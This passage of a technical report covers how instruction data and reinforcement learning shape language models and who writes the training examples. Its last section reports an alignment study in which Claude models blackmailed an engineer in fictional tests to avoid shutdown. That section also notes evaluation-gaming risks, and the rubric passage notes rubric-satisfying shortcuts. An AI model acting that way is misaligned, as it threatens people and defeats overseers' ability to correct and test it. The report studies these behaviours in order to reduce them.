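The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes. Training on demonstrations needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a demonstration mixes the solution method with incidental details, such as wording, and the loss trains the model to predict all of it. A reward for a right answer provides at most one bit of information per attempt, but that bit is relevant to solving the problem.

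With the same model and test, one training method needed a far larger adapter than the other. This complicates using adapter size to measure new ability, because a large adapter may reflect an inefficient method rather than a missing ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built their programs using prompts and supervised training, so reinforcement learning might have produced shorter ones.

The 13-parameter result also has less to do with pretraining than it first appears. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, and Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to perform equally well. The size of the gain is also uncertain. In a second set of tests, Morris and colleagues report that the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before the 13 parameters were trained and only 91.8% after. They suggest that the model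 may already be able to solve the problems, and that training may mainly change its style, for example by making its answers longer.

*The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) compresses a finished adapter as far as possible while keeping a chosen share of the tuned behaviour. The compressed size depended on how the adapter interacted with the model, not on the number of parameters or the dataset alone. When the training data contained errors, heavy compression could recover performance that the full adapter had destroyed. Some of an adapter's bits can therefore be useless or harmful, so counting them all overstates what the model usefully learned.

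### Counting what a model absorbs from data

Donoway and colleagues measure learning by how much better a model becomes at predicting answers. Their excess description length is

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L_test,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i just before the model first trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples. Suppose four examples have losses of 9, 3, 2 and 2 bits, and the final model's average loss on new examples is 2 bits. The total is 16, so the EDL is 16 − 8 = 8 bits, of which seven come from the first example.

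One example can have a large effect when the model only needs to identify what the user wants. Donoway and colleagues note that "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered "4", "2 × 2" or "A simple addition problem". A single demonstration may settle which kind of answer is right, and the model can then apply an ability it already has. But if the answers are random, the model may memorise them without getting any better at predicting new ones, so the expected EDL is zero.

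They expect elicitation and teaching to produce different patterns. When training elicits an ability, the EDL per example falls as the dataset grows, because the first few examples supply most of the useful information. When training teaches an ability, the EDL per example can rise at first, because the model may need several pieces before it can do the task. In one experiment they describe, teaching a model multiplication in advance changed the pattern on a later task from teaching to elicitation and cut the information needed for that task by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is a valuable check because the researchers had put the relevant skill into the model themselves. *Bits That Count* reports similar differences across several model families and tasks, including instruction following.

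It is hard to separate ability from format with this measure. A model that learns to begin with "The answer is" will predict the training answers better without getting better at the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. That works for a multiplication problem, but it is hard to apply to a request for a polite email or a simpler paragraph, where the wording is part of the answer. The result also depends on the training method, so comparisons between models must use the same one.

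### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, define superficial knowledge by where a model stores it. They froze all of a base model's weights except the output matrix, then trained a change to that matrix to bring the model's probabilities as close as possible to those of the tuned version. They counted whatever the resulting model could do as superficial knowledge, and its remaining difference from the tuned version as deeper knowledge.

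The table shows results for two sizes of Llama 2. The TruthfulQA figures are for answers that were both true and informative.

| Change to the base model | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% |
| URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 17.7% | 41% | 50% |
| Training on LIMA's data | 5.8% | 11.4% | 42% | 51% |
| New output matrix | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% |
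| Full chat version | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% |

Taking the two sizes together, the new output matrix recovered 58% of the chat models' gain on GSM8K and 78% on TruthfulQA. It also eliminated harmful answers in the safety tests, as full tuning did. The chat models' gains include the effect of RLHF.

In one problem, the models had to find the total cost of three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and gave $203. With the new output matrix, it correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. The chat model got the total right. Chen and colleagues conclude that the new matrix made the model set out its working, while reliable calculation depended on deeper changes.

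Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a change in the output matrix can bring out. When they tried Chen and colleagues' method on Olmo3-7B, it produced neither short programs nor high accuracy. A prompt can be much shorter than those programs and still affect the activations in every layer. A change deeper in the model can also elicit an existing ability, as when tuning strengthened Llama-3.1-8B's attention head for avoiding repetition. The method is therefore more useful for locating a change than for deciding whether the model learned something new.

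### Why there is no single percentage

The 58% for mathematics is one method's estimate of the elicited share, and other methods give very different figures for the same models. For the 7B model, the URIAL prompt recovered 6% of the chat version's gain on GSM8K, LIMA's data 11% and the new output matrix 53%. For the 13B model, the figures were 43%, 19% and 62%. Each figure shows only what one method recovered, and a better method might recover more.

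A percentage based on bits runs into a different problem. One could define the model's share of a task as

1 − C(T, d | θ) / C(T, d),

where C(T, d) is the complexity without the model. For Olmo3-7B at 67.6% on GSM8K, the numerator is at most 5 million bits. An obvious upper bound for the denominator is a program that contains the whole model, about 112 billion bits. The formula then gives 99.996%, but this mostly reflects the size of the model file. A far shorter program might reach the same score without a general language model, and nobody knows how short it could be. Vergara-Browne and colleagues leave the model's information about a task unmeasured for this reason.

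The answer also depends on how much help the base model may have. Li and Liu distinguish rare answers that repeated sampling can find from answers that require a series of unlikely steps. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. A complete solution would appear about once in ten billion attempts. If software checked each step before the model went on, the model would need only about a hundred tries at individual steps on average. Whether training elicited or created this ability depends on whether such a search counts as part of what the base model could already do.

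To show that training must have taught something, researchers would need a lower bound on the information the base model lacked. They can calculate one for random facts. If they assign 10,000 invented places at random to 100 countries, each assignment takes about 6.6 bits, so a model needs about 66,000 bits to learn them all, and pretraining cannot reduce that. Researchers have no comparable calculation for mathematics or rewriting, because a short program that nobody has found yet might bring out more of the ability.

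## Do people still need to write the examples?

If a base model already has most of the abilities that instruction data brings out, it might be able to write that data itself. GPT-3 did this in 2022, starting from fewer than 200 examples written by people. Models now write most of the answers in public collections of instruction data, and paid human work has moved towards writing expert answers and scoring guides.

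### How GPT-3 wrote its own demonstrations

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, began with 175 tasks that they wrote themselves, each with one instruction and one worked answer. (Yizhong Wang had also led *Super-NaturalInstructions*.) They used the largest GPT-3, a base model, to add to this pool in four steps:

1. **New instructions.** The software shows GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that GPT-3 wrote in earlier rounds. GPT-3 continues the list.
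2. **Sorting.** GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, using 31 sorted examples in its prompt.
3. **Inputs and answers.** For most tasks, GPT-3 writes an input and then the answer. For classification, it lists the possible labels first and writes an input for each.
4. **Filtering.** Software removes repetitive or unusable examples.

GPT-3 had responded to the moon-landing request with more requests. Instruction tuning has to remove that behavior, but the first step relies on it because the researchers wanted more requests. They treated classification tasks separately because when GPT-3 wrote the inputs first, they tended to share one label. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, for example, it mostly wrote correct sentences.

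The filter admits a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every instruction in the pool is below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order and compares it with their lengths. For example, if the pool contained "Write a short poem about the sea", the filter would reject "Write a short story about the sea", because the two share six of their seven words and score 0.86. It would accept "Compose some verses on the ocean", which asks for the same thing as the poem instruction, so the filter guarantees varied wording more than varied tasks.

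The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 answers. One of the researchers checked 200 random examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable and 54% of the examples had no faults. Wang and colleagues argue that the faulty examples still help because most have the right format. This fits Kung and Peng's finding that putting wrong answers in the right format into training prompts did almost no harm.

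Training GPT-3 on this data raised its score on the *Super-NaturalInstructions* test tasks by 33.1 points, nearly to that of the first InstructGPT model OpenAI offered to customers. On new requests written by experts, evaluators judged GPT-3's answers acceptable, allowing minor flaws, 5 percentage points less often than InstructGPT's. OpenAI had tuned that InstructGPT model on human demonstrations without reinforcement learning, so it is a reasonable comparison for testing whether people need to write the demonstrations. However, OpenAI's data was private, and the two datasets differed in many other ways.

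Because GPT-3 generated its own instruction data, the data could hardly contain knowledge that GPT-3 lacked. The only outside contributions were the 175 tasks, the prompts and the filters. This is some of the clearest evidence that instruction data can elicit abilities a model already has. The method also has a weakness, because training GPT-3 on its own wrong answers provides no signal that they are wrong.

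### Data from stronger models

*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) needed even less human writing. The researchers wrote 15 examples, showed a model three at a time and had it write a fourth. This gave them 64,000 examples, and rewording the instructions brought the total to about 240,000. But the model was already instruction-tuned, so the method still relied indirectly on human demonstrations.

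Alpaca, released by a Stanford group in March 2023, used the same approach. The group reused the 175 Self-Instruct tasks but had OpenAI's DaVinci003 write 52,000 new examples, which cost less than $500, or about a cent each. A model can learn both knowledge and a style of answering from a stronger model's examples, although Gudibande and colleagues found that broad conversational data mostly teaches style.

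### Open collections written by people

OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to build competing models, which made data like Alpaca's awkward for companies to use. The software company Databricks therefore asked its employees to write demonstrations, and told them not to use generative AI or any website except Wikipedia. Other groups recruited volunteers or paid annotators.

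| Collection | Writers | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly 15k (2023) | More than 5,000 Databricks employees | 15,011 pairs | Eight categories, of which open questions are the largest |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | More than 13,500 volunteers | 161,443 messages | Conversations in 35 languages, with quality ratings |
| No Robots (2023) | Annotators paid for by Hugging Face | 10,000 pairs | Ten categories, of which generation is the largest |
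| Aya (2024) | 2,997 contributors in 119 countries | About 204,000 pairs | Requests and answers in 65 languages |

OpenAI's early work was still a template when No Robots was made. In No Robots, 45.6% of the prompts are generation requests, 12.4% are open questions and 11.2% are brainstorming, the same shares that Ouyang and colleagues reported for prompts from OpenAI's customers.

*How Far Can Camels Go?* compared some of these collections with machine-written ones by tuning the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each. GPT-4 then judged the models' answers against DaVinci003's.

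| Training data | Writer of the answers | Win rate against DaVinci003 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 5.0% |
| Dolly | Employees | 13.7% |
| Alpaca | DaVinci003 | 21.9% |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 58.1% |
| Alpaca's requests with new answers | GPT-4 | 63.1% |

The two human collections differ more in win rate than OpenAssistant does from GPT-4's answers, so human authorship explains little here. The quality and fullness of the answers probably matter more, since Alpaca's win rate nearly tripled when a better model answered its requests. GPT-4 may also have favoured long answers and answers like its own, and the win rates closely tracked how many different words the models used. On MMLU, the models trained on the last four datasets in the table all scored between 43% and 47%.

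None of these comparisons isolates the effect of who wrote the examples, because the collections also differ in size, subject and language. Harada and colleagues' comparison of LIMA's data with Alpaca's has the same limitation. A cleaner experiment would have people and a model answer the same requests at the same length.

### Who writes the data for recent open models

Few companies publish their post-training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. Its Tulu 3 collection, from late 2024, has 939,344 examples. The table groups the examples by who wrote them.

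| Origin | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote the requests and the answers (Aya, No Robots, OpenAssistant) | 116,632 | 12% |
| Research datasets with added instructions (FLAN) | 89,982 | 10% |
| Chatbot users wrote the requests and GPT-4 the answers (WildChat) | 100,000 | 11% |
| Other sources, mostly written by models | 632,730 | 67% |

Most of the first row is Aya, a multilingual set, so human-written examples from outside Aya and the old research datasets make up less than 2% of the collection. Models also wrote many of the requests. For about 30% of the collection, the institute gave a model short descriptions of imaginary people and had it write problems or instructions to suit each one. Like the eight sampled instructions in Self-Instruct, the descriptions steer the model away from the topics it would otherwise write about most often.

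Since then, models that write out their reasoning have further reduced the share of examples written by people. SmolLM3's tuning data from 2025 contains about a billion tokens of answers without reasoning and 0.8 billion with it. Hugging Face had Qwen3-32B write answers to requests that came without reasoning. It also used models to produce some of the preference data for the next stage, treating Qwen3-32B's answer as the better one and a much smaller Qwen model's answer as the worse one. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute took requests from many existing collections, including real chats, and relied largely on reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B for the solutions. People would be unlikely to write thousands of tokens of reasoning for each of two million problems.

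Developers then filter the generated examples, usually by removing duplicates, checking answers with a program where possible, and having another model grade the rest. No exact figure exists for the human share across the industry, partly because the categories overlap. For example, when a model that learned from human demonstrations answers a real user's request, the resulting example is neither fully human nor fully synthetic.

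### A language with little data

Slovene has about two million speakers and around 40 billion tokens of available text, roughly a thousandth of what large English-centred models train on. In *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language*, Vreš, Arčon and colleagues (2026) describe GaMS3, a Slovene model with 12 billion parameters. They continued Gemma 3's pretraining on 140 billion tokens of Slovene, English and related languages, then tuned the model on about 196,000 examples.

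People wrote 459 of those examples, all safety prompts, and some of another 1,884 about Slovene words and usage. Most of the rest came from models or machine translation. For the general instructions, Vreš and colleagues adapted Self-Instruct but dropped the human-written seed tasks. They had found that a model left to choose its own topics covered them unevenly, so they picked 20 broad subjects by hand and divided each into 30 narrower ones. They also set quotas for writing tasks of 400 for each common type, such as emails and stories, and 25 for each rarer type, such as petitions and menus. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each wrote about half of this data.

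For the conversational data, users of an English-language chatbot site wrote the requests, a large Qwen model wrote the answers, and an earlier GaMS model translated both into Slovene. The researchers kept a translation only if its length was between 0.73 and 1.35 times that of the original, because translations outside this range often had missing or invented text. The data taught the model to call itself Qwen, so they generated new answers for the 694 conversations that mentioned the name. The model also answered English requests in Slovene until they added about 20,000 English examples.

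This chat data worked well. Two earlier GaMS models with 9 billion parameters differed only in their tuning data. The one tuned on translated conversations ranked near the top in blind comparisons by Slovene users, while the other ranked among the worst. GaMS3 won 61.2% of its decided comparisons, and Google's tuned Gemma 3 12B won 42.6%. GaMS3's figure comes from only 95 votes, and the model's extra pretraining probably helped too.

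Still, GaMS3 ranked slightly below the older models. Vreš and colleagues attribute this to its Slovene, which reads a little like machine translation, and they call the reliance on translated data the main drawback of their approach. A length check that catches missing paragraphs can't catch unnatural Slovene, so native speakers may be most useful here as editors. The project has already had them correct four machine-translated benchmarks, on which the specialised Slovene models beat practically all the multilingual open models.

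### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

Reinforcement learning can also start from a base model without any demonstrations. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They gave DeepSeek-V3-Base a short prompt describing an assistant that reasons about a question and then answers it, and used a program to reward correct final answers and the requested layout. They called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

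For each problem, the model made 16 attempts, and training compared their rewards using

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the reward for one attempt, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all 16 rewards. A positive A makes the attempt more probable and a negative A makes it less probable. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two attempts are right. The mean is 0.125, so each right attempt gets an A of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If all 16 attempts fail, they all have the same reward, and the problem teaches the model nothing. The base model must occasionally succeed at some problems for this training to begin.

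Training without demonstrations raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To build the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the team returned to the base model and first trained it on a few thousand demonstrations. These were worked solutions in a readable, conversational style, and some were R1-Zero outputs that people had edited. After a round of reinforcement learning, the team tuned on about 800,000 examples, including some 200,000 on subjects such as writing and factual questions. In the last round of reinforcement learning, reward models also judged helpfulness and safety.

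| Training from the same base model | AIME 2024 | IFEval | Win rate on open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only (R1-Zero) | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| The first few thousand demonstrations only | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| All stages (R1) | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

A few thousand demonstrations helped much more with instruction following than reinforcement learning on checkable problems did, but less with mathematics. The two methods are not fully independent, because R1-Zero, the model trained with reinforcement learning, helped write the demonstrations.

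R1-Zero also benefited from its pretraining data, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge included many web pages with answers by OpenAI models. The Allen Institute released a similar set of models, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, whose base model was trained on instruction data and other models' reasoning in mid-training. So reinforcement learning can replace the demonstrations in post-training for problems with checkable answers, but nobody has shown that it works on a model that was never trained on demonstrations. And a program can't check whether a paragraph has become simpler without losing its point, or whether a list of ideas is any good, so someone still has to say what counts as a good answer to such requests.

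### What people are paid to write

Some people still write complete demonstrations, but on subjects that require expertise. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering expert questions, and OpenAI used the answers to help its models with similar questions from customers. One question asked them to compare methods for studying regulatory DNA and recommend how to test thousands of disease-linked variants on a budget under $50,000.

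Each question took about two hours, so an answer cost around $200, some 20,000 times as much as an Alpaca example. A thousand such answers, the size of LIMA's training set, would cost $200,000. Spending that much makes sense only if the answers contain something a model cannot produce cheaply, such as the practical judgement of someone who has run the experiments. Demonstrations like these are more likely to teach a model something new than most of the data described so far.

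People also write down what a good answer needs. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* describes a project on which hundreds of people wrote requests, ideal responses and then detailed checklists of criteria, which workers call rubrics. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that companies use rubrics both to teach models and to evaluate their responses.

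A rubric can turn a judgement into a reward. Suppose a teacher asks for a simpler version of a news story about a flood. The rubric might give four points for keeping the date and the number of homes damaged, three for adding no facts, two for short sentences and one for explaining the word "levee". A grading model marks each criterion, so an answer that fails only the last scores 9 out of 10. An ideal response shows one acceptable version, whereas a rubric can score any version the trained model produces, including ones the rubric's writer never thought of. Rubrics should therefore suit rewriting and brainstorming, where many answers are good. But the trained model may learn to satisfy the rubric and neglect whatever its writer forgot to include.

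Companies also pay journalists to improve their models. Nieman Lab spoke to several who took projects on Scale AI's platform Outlier because staff jobs and freelance assignments were becoming scarce. Some were supplementing their income, and others had replaced journalism entirely with this work. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* (2026), a reporter who has worked for Meta compares AI to a car and humans to its fuel.

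The work is unstable and secretive. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in an account excerpted by Longreads (2026), describes writing rubrics for a living and losing seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Contractors sign strict non-disclosure agreements, and some never learn whose model they are training. As a result, outsiders can't count the human-written examples used to train the leading commercial models, as they can for Tulu 3.

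### Demonstrations that give reasons

Anthropic's recent work on its Claude models suggests that people can also contribute by writing principles and letting a model turn them into examples. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional tests that gave it a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in an average of 22% of cases across three such tests.

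The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training on similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well. Claude wrote the scenarios and the answers, and a filter removed any answer that chose the unethical option. The researchers then gave Claude an extra instruction while it wrote its answers, for example to think carefully about its role and be open about uncertainty, and deleted the instruction before training. These answers were more likely to explain why the unethical option was wrong. In another dataset, a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice.

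| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with answers that reason about values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Every example in the second row showed the right choice in nearly the same situation as the test, but training on them made only a modest difference. Giving reasons helped much more, and the result was similar when the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 conversations. The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much test-like data, although it contained no case in which the AI itself had to act.

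The models differed more in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases can be harmful, because the problem remains but the test no longer detects it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

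The researchers conclude that demonstrations of good behaviour are often insufficient. But the advice data also consists of demonstrations, so the contrast is between examples that show a choice and examples that explain one. The explanations may not fully account for the difference, because the better answers were also revised more. In the last step, Claude compared its advice with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the answer to fit. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

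The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. When they turned the documents into questions and answers, the models learned the contents less well and made more things up. They suggest that documents are better for teaching a model knowledge, and conversations are better for teaching it how to use that knowledge. Xue and colleagues had found something similar for medicine, law and finance.

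Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice data that improved it, much as GPT-3 had written its own demonstrations four years earlier. It could already give the better answers when it was given the constitution and allowed to revise, and training made it give them without either. People had written the constitution, designed the steps and chosen the tests. Those tests cover only a limited set of situations, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in others.
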